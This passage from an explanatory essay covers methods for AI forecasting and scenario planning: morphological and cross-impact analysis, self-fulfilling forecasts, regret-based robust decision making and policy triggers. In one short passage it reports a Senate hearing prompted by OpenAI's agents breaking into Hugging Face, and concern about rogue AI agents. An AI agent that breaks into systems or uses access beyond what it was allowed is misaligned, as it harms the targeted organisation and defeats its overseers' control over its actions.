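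Mowshowitz thinks the problem has no good solution, since any story has to choose one path and balance realism against hope. Ngo suggested leaving out the dates, but Mowshowitz expects that critics would then have complained about their absence. Both have a point, but the main text could still do more. Mowshowitz expects most people to know the plan only as a few sentences, and those people won't open a supplement. Labeling each major event in the main text as a hope or a prediction, with a rough probability, would at least help everyone who reads the story itself.

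### Keeping many futures in view

Other methods avoid choosing a single story. One is *morphological analysis*, which combines uncertainties and discards inconsistent sets. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) used it for CFG's five scenarios.

Kyle Kilian applied it to advanced AI on a much larger scale. The survey sheet for the project, Kilian's *AI Alternative Futures*, lists 14 uncertainties, including the speed of takeoff, who develops the technology and how strong international governance is. Ten of them have three possible states and four have four, so the number of combinations is

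3¹⁰ × 4⁴ = 15,116,544

Nobody could read that many scenarios, but an analyst can check the states in pairs instead. There are only 981 pairs, and rejecting one removes every combination that contains it. For example, deciding that a government-led arms race cannot coexist with a strong international safety regime would remove about 1.26 million combinations.

Kilian also asked experts to rate how plausible each state was and how it would affect security. According to Convergence Analysis, a research group that reviewed such methods, Kilian and colleagues then used a computer to find four scenarios that matched clusters in the experts' answers. The scenarios are only as good a guide to the future as those answers, and Kilian states in the instructions that the ratings are not meant as predictions.

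A map like this can show how uncertainties interact. Convergence Analysis notes that someone might generally prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, but prefer the earlier date if alignment were easy. A scenario writer who picks one date and one level of difficulty wouldn't need to consider how the two interact.

The map leaves out the order of events and the reasons for them. An analyst can also discard the real future by mistaking an unusual combination for an impossible one. For example, the US and the Soviet Union agreed to limits on their arms race in 1972, which an analyst might have assumed rivals would never do. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to include elements of each of its five scenarios. That is sensible, but the scenarios then overlap, so nobody can give them probabilities that add up to 100 percent.

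*Cross-impact analysis* keeps the probabilities by asking experts to estimate the chance of each event and how much that chance would change if each of the other events happened. Suppose they give a serious AI accident by 2035 a 30 percent chance and an agreement to limit AI a 20 percent chance overall, rising to 40 percent if the accident happens. If the accident doesn't happen, the chance of an agreement must be about 11 percent for the overall chance to be 20 percent. The chance of both events is 12 percent (0.30 × 0.40), twice what it would be if they were unrelated.

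With more events, a computer can run through the list thousands of times, deciding whether each event happens and adjusting the chances of the rest as it goes. It then counts how often each combination occurs. This avoids the main weakness of the simple chain, which is assuming that steps are independent. But 30 events require 870 judgements about how one event affects another, and most of them will be guesses. Judging events in pairs also misses cases where two events have an effect only in combination, such as an accident that leads to an agreement only if the two governments are already talking.

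Both methods also lose much of what makes scenario scrutiny useful. An analyst can mark "verified agreement" and "AGI by 2030" as compatible without asking who would build the inspection equipment, or when. Larsen would prefer many competing detailed stories, including one about an arms-control treaty for AI chips and one about a single international project to develop advanced AI. That would keep the benefits of detail and make it harder to become attached to one future. But *AI 2040* took up most of the AI Futures Project's time for a year, so researchers can write only a few such stories. A map of the combinations could help them choose stories that differ in important ways.

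## Can a forecast change the future it describes?

Some officials and executives read the AI scenarios that try to predict their decisions, and they may act differently as a result. A forecaster predicting a single number can sometimes account for this reaction and still publish a correct forecast, but nobody knows how to do that for a whole scenario. *AI 2027* has had powerful readers, but there is little public evidence that it changed a major government decision.

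### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

Publishing a forecast can make it more likely to come true (a *self-fulfilling* forecast) or less likely (a *self-defeating* one). Suppose an analyst predicts that companies will race to build AGI by 2029. A chief executive believes the forecast and orders more chips to avoid being left behind, rivals do the same, and the race speeds up. Now suppose a scenario describes spies stealing a company's best model in 2028. The company's head of security reads the scenario and tightens access to the model, so the theft fails.

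Forecasts can influence the events they predict, an effect called *reflexivity*. Sarma and colleagues give Moore's Law as an example. It began as Gordon Moore's observation about how fast computer chips were improving, and the semiconductor industry then built its technology roadmaps around it. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted pace. The forecast was useful partly because it was self-fulfilling, since it let companies, investors and governments plan for the same future.

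The effect of an AGI forecast is harder to predict. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent but also make regulation seem more urgent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. A forecast of AGI by 2028 could therefore speed up its arrival if investors respond with more funding, or delay it if legislators respond with regulation.

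### A number that allows for its own effect

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked whether a published forecast could still be correct once people reacted to it. Herbert Simon asked the same question about election forecasts that year. All three concluded that some published value will prove correct if people's reaction is *continuous*, meaning that a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the outcome.

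For example, suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p that a serious AI accident will happen by 2035. The higher the number, the more precautions people take, so the real chance of an accident becomes

R(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p

| Published forecast | Real chance after people react |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 100% | 10% |

If nobody expected an accident, the chance of one would be 60 percent. A forecaster who published that figure would be wrong, because people would take precautions that cut the chance to 30 percent. If R(p) is the chance of an accident after a forecast of p is published, the correct forecast is the value for which R(p) = p, called a *fixed point*. Here it is 40 percent.

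The same argument works for any continuous reaction. The real chance cannot be below a published forecast of 0 percent or above one of 100 percent, so the two must be equal at some forecast in that range. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts of several numbers at once.

The theorem doesn't give the number, so the forecaster has to know how people will react or find it by trial and error. In the example, someone who kept replacing the forecast with the latest real chance would publish 60, 30, 45 and 37.5 percent, getting closer to 40 each time. That could work for a price, which people can observe every day, but nobody can observe the real chance of a single accident, only whether it happens.

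### When reactions jump

Suppose a government will ban the most dangerous AI research if the published chance of an accident is 50 percent or more, and will otherwise do nothing. The actual chance is 70 percent without the ban and 10 percent with it. Any published forecast below 50 percent is then too low, and any forecast of 50 percent or more is too high, so no published forecast can be correct.

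Election forecasts nearly meet the continuity condition, because millions of people read them and each reader has only one vote. But AI policy may depend on a few governments, each of which either signs a treaty or doesn't. A forecaster who is unsure where a government's threshold lies can average over the possibilities and find a number that matches their own expectations, but once the government has reacted, the real chance will still be either 70 or 10 percent.

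Later research disagrees on whether accurate public predictions are always possible. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data. More recently, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* reported that accurate prediction is always possible, however much predictions influence events.

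Whether forecasts can be accurate in cases like the ban depends on whether accuracy is judged on average or case by case. Across many such cases, a forecaster could publish 49 percent in two-thirds and 50 percent in the rest. Accidents would then happen in half of all cases, almost exactly matching the average forecast, though every individual forecast would be badly wrong. Being right on average is little help to someone forecasting a single treaty or takeoff.

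It is harder to adjust a story for its effect on readers than to adjust a probability. A forecaster can lower a probability from 60 to 40 percent, but a story can't be adjusted along a scale. In *AI 2027*, the theft of an AI model draws the US government into the project. If readers prevented the theft, the later events would need a different cause, and the rewritten story would prompt different reactions. An author could keep revising without ever reaching a version that accounted for how readers would react to it.

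### What has *AI 2027* changed?

There is good evidence that *AI 2027* got attention. Rodriguez and Cox say that millions of people have read it, including the US vice president, JD Vance. The evidence about Vance is a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, in which Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on" (quoted in *AI #117*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter). Vance didn't name the guest, but Douthat had just interviewed Kokotajlo, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025).

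Vance's other answers suggest that the scenario had not persuaded him of its main forecast. He expected "a relatively slow pace of change" and did not think AI would put large numbers of people out of work. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans could end up "enslaved" by Chinese-controlled AI.

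People can reasonably read Vance's answer in opposite ways. Someone who hoped the scenario would win support for a pause could say it failed, since Vance immediately turned to the race with China. But American officials were talking about that race long before 2025, and Vance didn't dismiss a pause. Mowshowitz found the answer better than expected and took it as a sign that Vance might accept a pause if China joined. Anyone measuring the influence of *AI 2027* would need to know what Vance would have said without reading it, and we can't tell that from his answer.

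Sixteen months later, Vance was still resisting calls to slow down. Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, reports that he found AI companies' requests for regulation "a bit of a Trojan horse" and did not think Americans should be scared, though he said the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it intelligently. A very senior official had read the scenario, but policy had not clearly changed as a result.

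In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), his opening statement to senators on 30 September, Kokotajlo repeated his forecast of about a 50 percent chance that AI companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. He also recommended measures that would make this less likely. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend around half of their compute on AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to, for example, 10 percent, with the rest going to customers and safety research. If the government followed this advice and AI research was not automated by the end of 2028 as a result, his testimony would have helped prevent the outcome he forecast.

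The scenario's fame may have helped Kokotajlo get invited, but the hearing had a more immediate cause. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that the hearing focused largely on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead, so the hearing did not show agreement on Kokotajlo's main recommendation.

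New legislation is just as hard to attribute to *AI 2027*. In September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) links the proposal to concern about rogue AI agents. The scenario may have prepared some politicians to take the break-ins seriously, but the break-ins could have led to the same bill without it.

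Better evidence would be a record of an official changing a decision and giving the scenario as a reason. Even that would not be conclusive, because politicians sometimes cite a document to support what they already wanted to do. Kokotajlo proposed a stricter test for company leaders who have agreed to "pace the frontier". If they do it, he said, progress towards automated AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic will measurably slow. A slowdown could also come from a chip shortage or research getting harder, so anyone using this test should check whether the companies had moved compute away from research.

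### Forecasters with an interest in the result

AI companies can do more than most forecasters to make their own predictions come true. Sarma and colleagues put annual spending on AI infrastructure by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion. This spending is evidence that the companies' leaders expect a lot from AI, because the companies will lose money if their leaders are wrong. But the companies that invest the most are often the ones that predict the fastest progress. Their forecasts help justify the spending, which in turn makes the forecasts look credible, so an outsider who treats the forecasts and the spending as separate evidence counts the same belief twice.

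The spending is also a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. A company that sees only a small chance of AGI soon might still spend heavily because it could not risk a rival getting there first. Investors in AI companies may try to influence what others expect by moving prediction market prices, which is easiest when few people are trading.

Companies also influence the evidence that other forecasters use. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not been told, and the arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The companies also own most of the data on how much AI speeds up AI research. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the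 organisations whose futures they predict.

The AI Futures Project is separate from the companies, but it campaigns for policies as well as making forecasts. On 5 August 2026 it published proposals for regulating American AI, and eleven days later it published new forecasts of when AI would automate coding. Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead worked on both. Someone who wants urgent regulation has a reason to prefer early dates, just as a company seeking investment does. In the group's favour, it changed its forecasts to later dates in December 2025, although this weakened the case for urgency. Its staff may also campaign because of their forecasts, rather than adjust their forecasts to suit the campaign.

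Financially independent forecasters may still lack independent judgement. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes. If several groups move their forecast dates earlier after talking to the same researchers, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### A heeded warning looks like an error

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance of a serious AI accident. The government responds with strict safety rules that cut the chance to 10 percent, and no accident happens. The forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.36, while a sceptic who said 10 percent all along gets 0.01 (lower is better). The sceptic looks far more accurate, even if the government acted only because of the warning and an accident was likely without the rules.

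The same reasoning gives bad forecasters an excuse, since anyone whose predicted disaster fails to happen can claim that people listened. That claim is credible only if someone took a precaution after the warning that could plausibly have prevented the disaster. For instance, if AI has not automated AI research by the end of 2028, Kokotajlo could credit his testimony for that only if someone had slowed the companies down.

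A self-fulfilling forecast has the opposite problem, because it can score well without showing any foresight. If a company predicts a breakthrough in 2029 and then spends whatever it takes to meet the date, its success is evidence of its resources more than of its forecasting skill.

Scoring can even reward an influential forecaster for publishing a dishonest number. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that such a forecaster gains both from being accurate and from making the outcome more predictable. Suppose the chance of an AI arms race rises with the published forecast:

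R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

The only correct forecast is 50 percent, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster publishes 100 percent, the chance of a race rises to 80 percent and the expected score improves to 0.20. Publishing 0 percent cuts the chance to 20 percent and earns the same 0.20. The scoring rule therefore rewards both false forecasts equally, despite their opposite effects on the chance of a race. Few forecasters have this much influence, but the problem grows as governments listen to them more.

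### Partial remedies

The most useful remedy is to state in advance what response the forecast assumes. A forecaster could give a 50 percent chance that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2028 if the leading companies keep using at least 40 percent of their compute for research. If the companies cut this to 10 percent, the forecast no longer applies, so nobody should count it as wrong. The forecaster has to publish the threshold with the forecast, or they could choose a convenient one afterwards.

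A forecaster can also cover both possibilities. Suppose the chance of automation by that date is 50 percent without a slowdown and 10 percent with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 20 percent. The overall chance is then

0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 42%

People can later score the forecast of a slowdown and whichever of the two conditional forecasts had its condition met. They can never score the other one, so a forecaster who is always wrong about futures that governments avoid could still have an excellent record.

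Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts because decision-makers want to know how their choices would change the outcome. But comparing two conditional forecasts can give the wrong answer. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very dangerous or fairly safe, and strict rules would halve the risk of an accident in either case:

| | Chance that the government acts | Risk without rules | Risk with rules |
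|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very dangerous | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| AI is fairly safe | 20% | 10% | 5% |

A well-informed forecaster would give a 25 percent chance of an accident if the government imposes rules and a 20 percent chance if it does not. The chance is higher with rules only because governments mostly impose them when AI is dangerous. To avoid concluding that the rules cause accidents, forecasters should compare the two policies at the same level of danger, as the rows of the table do.

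Forecasters who only want to test their skill fairly can seal their forecasts until the date has passed. A sealed forecast cannot change anyone's behaviour, so it cannot serve as a warning.

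## How can decisions rest on scenarios that will probably not come true?

A government can use a scenario without believing it will come true. Officials can assess how a policy would turn out in each of many scenarios and look for one that does tolerably well in nearly all of them. A Californian water agency used this method to change its plans. For AI, think tanks and governments have published tools and guidance, but the two efforts described below include no example of a decision that they changed.

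### Testing policies instead of predicting

An ordinary decision analysis starts from the probability of each outcome and recommends the policy with the best average result. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on those probabilities, or even on how to model the problem. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, proposed an alternative for such cases, now called *robust decision making*. A *robust* policy performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures and by the standards of people with different values. The analysis goes roughly like this:

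1. The people involved list the policies they could adopt, the uncertainties they can't control and the results they care about.
2. A computer model calculates how each policy performs in hundreds to millions of futures.
3. Analysts search for futures in which a promising policy fails, and work out what those futures have in common.
4. They revise the policy and test it again.
5. They state which futures the final policy still handles badly, so that whoever adopts it knows what they are betting on.

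Lempert and his co-authors tested policies for sustainable development across many scenarios for the twenty-first century. No fixed policy was robust. The most promising policy set ten-year environmental milestones and adjusted its measures every year to reach them, within a limit on costs.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND tested the long-range plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California, in 200 simulated futures in 2007. The plan cost at least 20 percent more than expected in about 120 of them. These overruns occurred only when rainfall declined, less of the rain reached the aquifers, and climate change affected imported water more than expected, all in the same future. Checking the plan every five years and correcting it when necessary cut the number of overruns to about 30. The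 agency adopted these checks along with more recycling and water storage, which cut the number to 25. Most of the improvement came from agreeing to correct the plan later, which even customers who doubted climate change could support.

In the same year, the US Congress debated renewing federal terrorism insurance. Two government agencies had concluded that renewal would cost taxpayers money, assuming that a future Congress would give uninsured property owners nothing after a large attack. RAND varied that assumption along with 16 others and found that the insurance saved money in most cases. Congress renewed it. This account comes from the RAND researchers themselves, and Congress might have renewed the insurance anyway. The example is still relevant to AI because the result depended on how a future government would behave.

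No model of AI is as reliable as a model of a water supply. But forecasters already run the AI Futures Model many times with different settings, mostly to see how widely its predicted dates vary. They could use the same runs to find out under what conditions a particular policy fails, although they would have to add the politics themselves.

### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented to show the method. They are the losses, in arbitrary units, from three policies in three possible futures.

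| Policy | Fast and dangerous AI | Slow AI | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy preparation | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Light preparation with a trigger | 25 | 5 | 3 |
| No preparation | 100 | 20 | 0 |

Heavy preparation costs the same whatever happens. Light preparation is cheaper and comes with a *trigger*, a pre-agreed sign that the government should do more.

Lempert and colleagues compare policies by their *regret*, which is how much worse a policy does than the best available policy in the same future:

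regret = loss from the policy − smallest loss from any policy in that future

The smallest losses are 10, 5 and 0, which gives these regrets:

| Policy | Fast and dangerous AI | Slow AI | Plateau | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy preparation | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Light preparation with a trigger | 15 | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| No preparation | 90 | 15 | 0 | 90 |

A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret should prepare heavily, and it can reach this conclusion without estimating probabilities.

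Someone willing to estimate them can compare expected losses instead. If fast AI has a 20 percent chance and the other two futures 40 percent each, light preparation has an expected loss of

0.2 × 25 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 8.2

This is lower than the expected loss of 10 from heavy preparation. If the chances are 40, 30 and 30 percent, the expected loss from light preparation rises to 12.4, so heavy preparation is better. Heavy preparation becomes the better choice when the chance of fast AI reaches about 29 percent, provided the other two futures stay equally likely. Doing nothing is best only if a plateau is more than 83 percent likely.

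People who disagree about AI can therefore still agree on a policy. An economist who gives fast AI a 5 percent chance and a forecaster who gives it 25 percent should both choose light preparation if they accept the losses in the table. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) hopes that methods like this can repair "fractured conversations" between experts, decision-makers and the public.

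Light preparation also depends on the trigger working. If the government notices the sign too late and its loss from fast AI is 60 instead of 25, heavy preparation becomes the better choice once the chance of fast AI reaches 11 percent.

### RAND's recommendations for AI

Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than picking one date and planning for it. They point out that military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan even if they consider one unlikely. They also want forecasts linked to choices, because an official who is told that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still doesn't know whether a given policy would change that chance. Conditional forecasts can help, because they estimate how likely the event is if the policy is adopted.

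Another of their recommendations is to set triggers in advance and match them to the policy:

- **Security measures** should respond as soon as a dangerous capability exists. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it.
- **Support for research and innovation** should continue whatever the forecasts say, because stopping and restarting it is expensive.
- **Help for workers** can follow changes in jobs and wages, but governments have to create the programmes and set aside the money years earlier.

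Some investments are worthwhile on any timeline, such as hiring technical experts, learning to test AI systems and setting up forums for international talks.

The review is less clear about what should happen when AI reaches a trigger. Its summary recommends explicit triggers, but a later chapter warns against treating indicators as "trip wires" for automatic responses. AI has already crossed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, such as passing professional exams, and no single one changed policy dramatically. The two positions are compatible if a trigger requires officials to reassess a policy by a fixed date but leaves the outcome open. That is sensible when the right response is unclear, but it also allows officials to reassess the policy and then do nothing.

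### Has AI reached RAND's triggers?

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers: AI completing multiweek software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume slow progress. By early December 2026, AI had not clearly done either, but it was close enough to both that a review already seems justified.

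A two-week software project takes one person about 80 hours. In February 2026, the best AI systems could complete 12-hour tasks about half the time, so this length would have to double about 2.7 times to reach 80 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that task length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, it would reach 80 hours in September 2027. At the faster pace seen since early 2024, it would reach 80 hours in October 2026.

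Evidence from inside the companies is mixed. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. These results are well short of reliable multiweek work. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced the same month contains 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, far more than a person could write in a few weeks. AI may therefore meet this trigger in fields where a computer can check every step long before it meets it in ordinary software projects.

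The trigger for AI research is harder to check. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That is well below half, but METR reported in November that the pace of improvement at Anthropic had doubled, which suggests a higher figure. Mowshowitz gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. That range corresponds to automating 23 to 67 percent of the work under METR's simple formula for how automation speeds up research. These percentages are probably somewhat too high, because they assume that AI caused all of the acceleration, and METR attributes only most of it to AI.

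Leading a project, finishing a task unaided and speeding up research are different things, so people could argue for months about whether AI has reached the trigger. A better trigger would specify what is measured, who measures it and what happens when it is reached. Governments might also need legal access to company data, since METR could not publish most of its best evidence. METR reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. Even a clear result would need careful interpretation because, as Sarma and colleagues note, more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its current pace.

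AI can also approach a trigger very quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes a forecast that started from a record of about five hours and had a median of 24 hours for the end of the year. The record was already 12 hours in February. An agency that checked once a year could miss most of the warning.

Laws take even longer. CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* notes that the EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass and will be difficult to amend. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it grows 512-fold in three years. A government that wanted a law in place by the time AI could do two-week projects would have to start work on it when AI could do only nine-minute tasks. With a doubling time of seven months, it could wait until AI could do tasks of a little over two hours. For anything urgent, a legislature would need to grant officials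 the necessary powers in advance, for use only once the trigger is met.

### Linking long stories to near-term checks

Foresight Institute's two AI Pathways scenarios run to 2035, and most officials can't wait that long to see whether they come true. Metaculus questions about the scenarios' milestones, which stay open until 2030, allow earlier checks. Until November 2025, the institute also offered $5,000 in prizes to the eight people who wrote the best comments on the questions. The prizes did not depend on the accuracy of the forecasts.

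A milestone is informative only if it is much more likely in one future than in the others. Suppose an official gives the Tool AI future a 10 percent chance, and a certain milestone has a 60 percent chance of happening if the world is heading toward that future and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. The official should raise the estimate to 25 percent if the milestone happens and lower it to about 5 percent if it doesn't. If the milestone were equally likely either way, the estimate would stay at 10 percent.

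Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* advises policymakers to consider how their proposals might need to change in different futures, and funders to look for areas where their support would make a difference. It reports no policy or grant that changed as a result. The scenarios may still help people think about which options to keep open. In a comment on the launch post, a project member said people mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution that would let society develop AGI later, when better prepared.

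The Government Office for Science gives British officials more detailed instructions. It recommends three exercises:

- **Backcasting:** officials describe the future they want in 2030 and work backwards to the steps needed to reach it.
- **Stress testing:** they try a policy in all five scenarios, noting where it fails and who would lose from it.
- **Considering shocks:** they ask what would happen if a policy failed, a trend stopped or something unexpected occurred. For instance, safety checks agreed with leading AI companies might fail because nobody can test a general system in all its uses.

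The guidance also recommends that officials work out what to measure to know which future is approaching. The scenarios come without probabilities, so officials can compare regrets but would have to estimate the probabilities themselves to calculate an expected loss.

The Department of Health and Social Care tried the method with three of the five scenarios, extending them further into the future and testing them in interviews with clinicians, regulators and other experts. It left out both scenarios in which AI progress slows, because it took advanced AI as given. This made the exercise more manageable, but it also kept the department from finding out which of its plans would waste money if progress stalled.

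The Government Office for Science says departments across government have used the earlier set of scenarios to test policies. It does not name any decision that changed as a result, and its account of the health department's work describes the method but not the results. Officials may have changed plans without saying so publicly, but there is no public evidence yet that using the scenarios has improved policy.

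### When the choice of futures decides the answer

An analyst can change the recommended policy just by changing the list of futures. Removing fast AI from the worked example lowers the largest regret for light preparation to 3 and leaves it at 10 for heavy preparation, so light preparation becomes the recommended policy.

Adding a policy that nobody would choose can have the same effect. Suppose a fourth policy, all-out acceleration, loses 150 if AI is fast and dangerous and 20 if it is slow, but gains 8 if progress reaches a plateau. Its largest regret is 140, so it is the worst choice. But it raises the best result in the plateau, which increases the largest regret of heavy preparation from 10 to 18. The largest regret of light preparation stays at 15, so light preparation becomes the recommended policy.

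Lempert and colleagues accept that a narrow set of futures is the greatest weakness of their approach. They therefore generate a very large set, err on the side of including implausible futures, and remove those that don't survive closer examination. They identify the futures that matter by searching for those in which the policy fails. This is a good answer to the objection that an analyst hand-picked a few convenient stories.

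However, it makes another problem worse. For almost any policy, a large enough set of futures will include one in which the policy is disastrous, and a government that looks only at its largest regret will base its choice on that future, however unlikely it is. Lempert and his co-authors acknowledge that the rule can be too sensitive to improbable disasters, and that people can manipulate it by misstating how much weight they give to different futures. They therefore use regret mainly to find a policy's weaknesses, and bring in probabilities later, when only a few important uncertainties remain. Decision-makers can then ask how likely the bad future would have to be to change their choice, as with the 29 percent in the example.

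### What it costs to prepare for extremes

Money and staff used to prepare for fast and dangerous AI could instead go to present problems. Sarma and colleagues add that badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, hold back open-source development and weaken defensive uses of AI. Some of these losses are easy to overlook because nobody can count research that never took place. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the prospect of a catastrophe can be used to justify almost any amount of spending on safety.

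Robust decision making partly answers this objection because it can count these harms too. If heavy preparation would hold back useful medicines, its loss should be higher than 10 in the futures where AI turns out to be safe. Raising it from 10 to 16 in the plateau would be enough to make light preparation the choice whose largest regret is smallest. But it is hard to put a number on medicines that nobody developed, and an analyst who leaves them out will recommend too much preparation.

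Governments can also start with measures that would be useful even if AI progress stopped, such as building the ability to test existing systems. These measures may not be enough if AI progresses very fast. Sarma and colleagues concede that if AGI arrives within one to four years, many of their recommended preparations would not be ready in time, so they suggest starting immediately with the quickest ones.

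Light preparation with a trigger avoids some of the cost, but leaders can misuse it. Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive so that they can postpone a hard choice or leave it to a successor. This is harder if they publish the trigger, the date of the next check and the name of the official responsible for acting.
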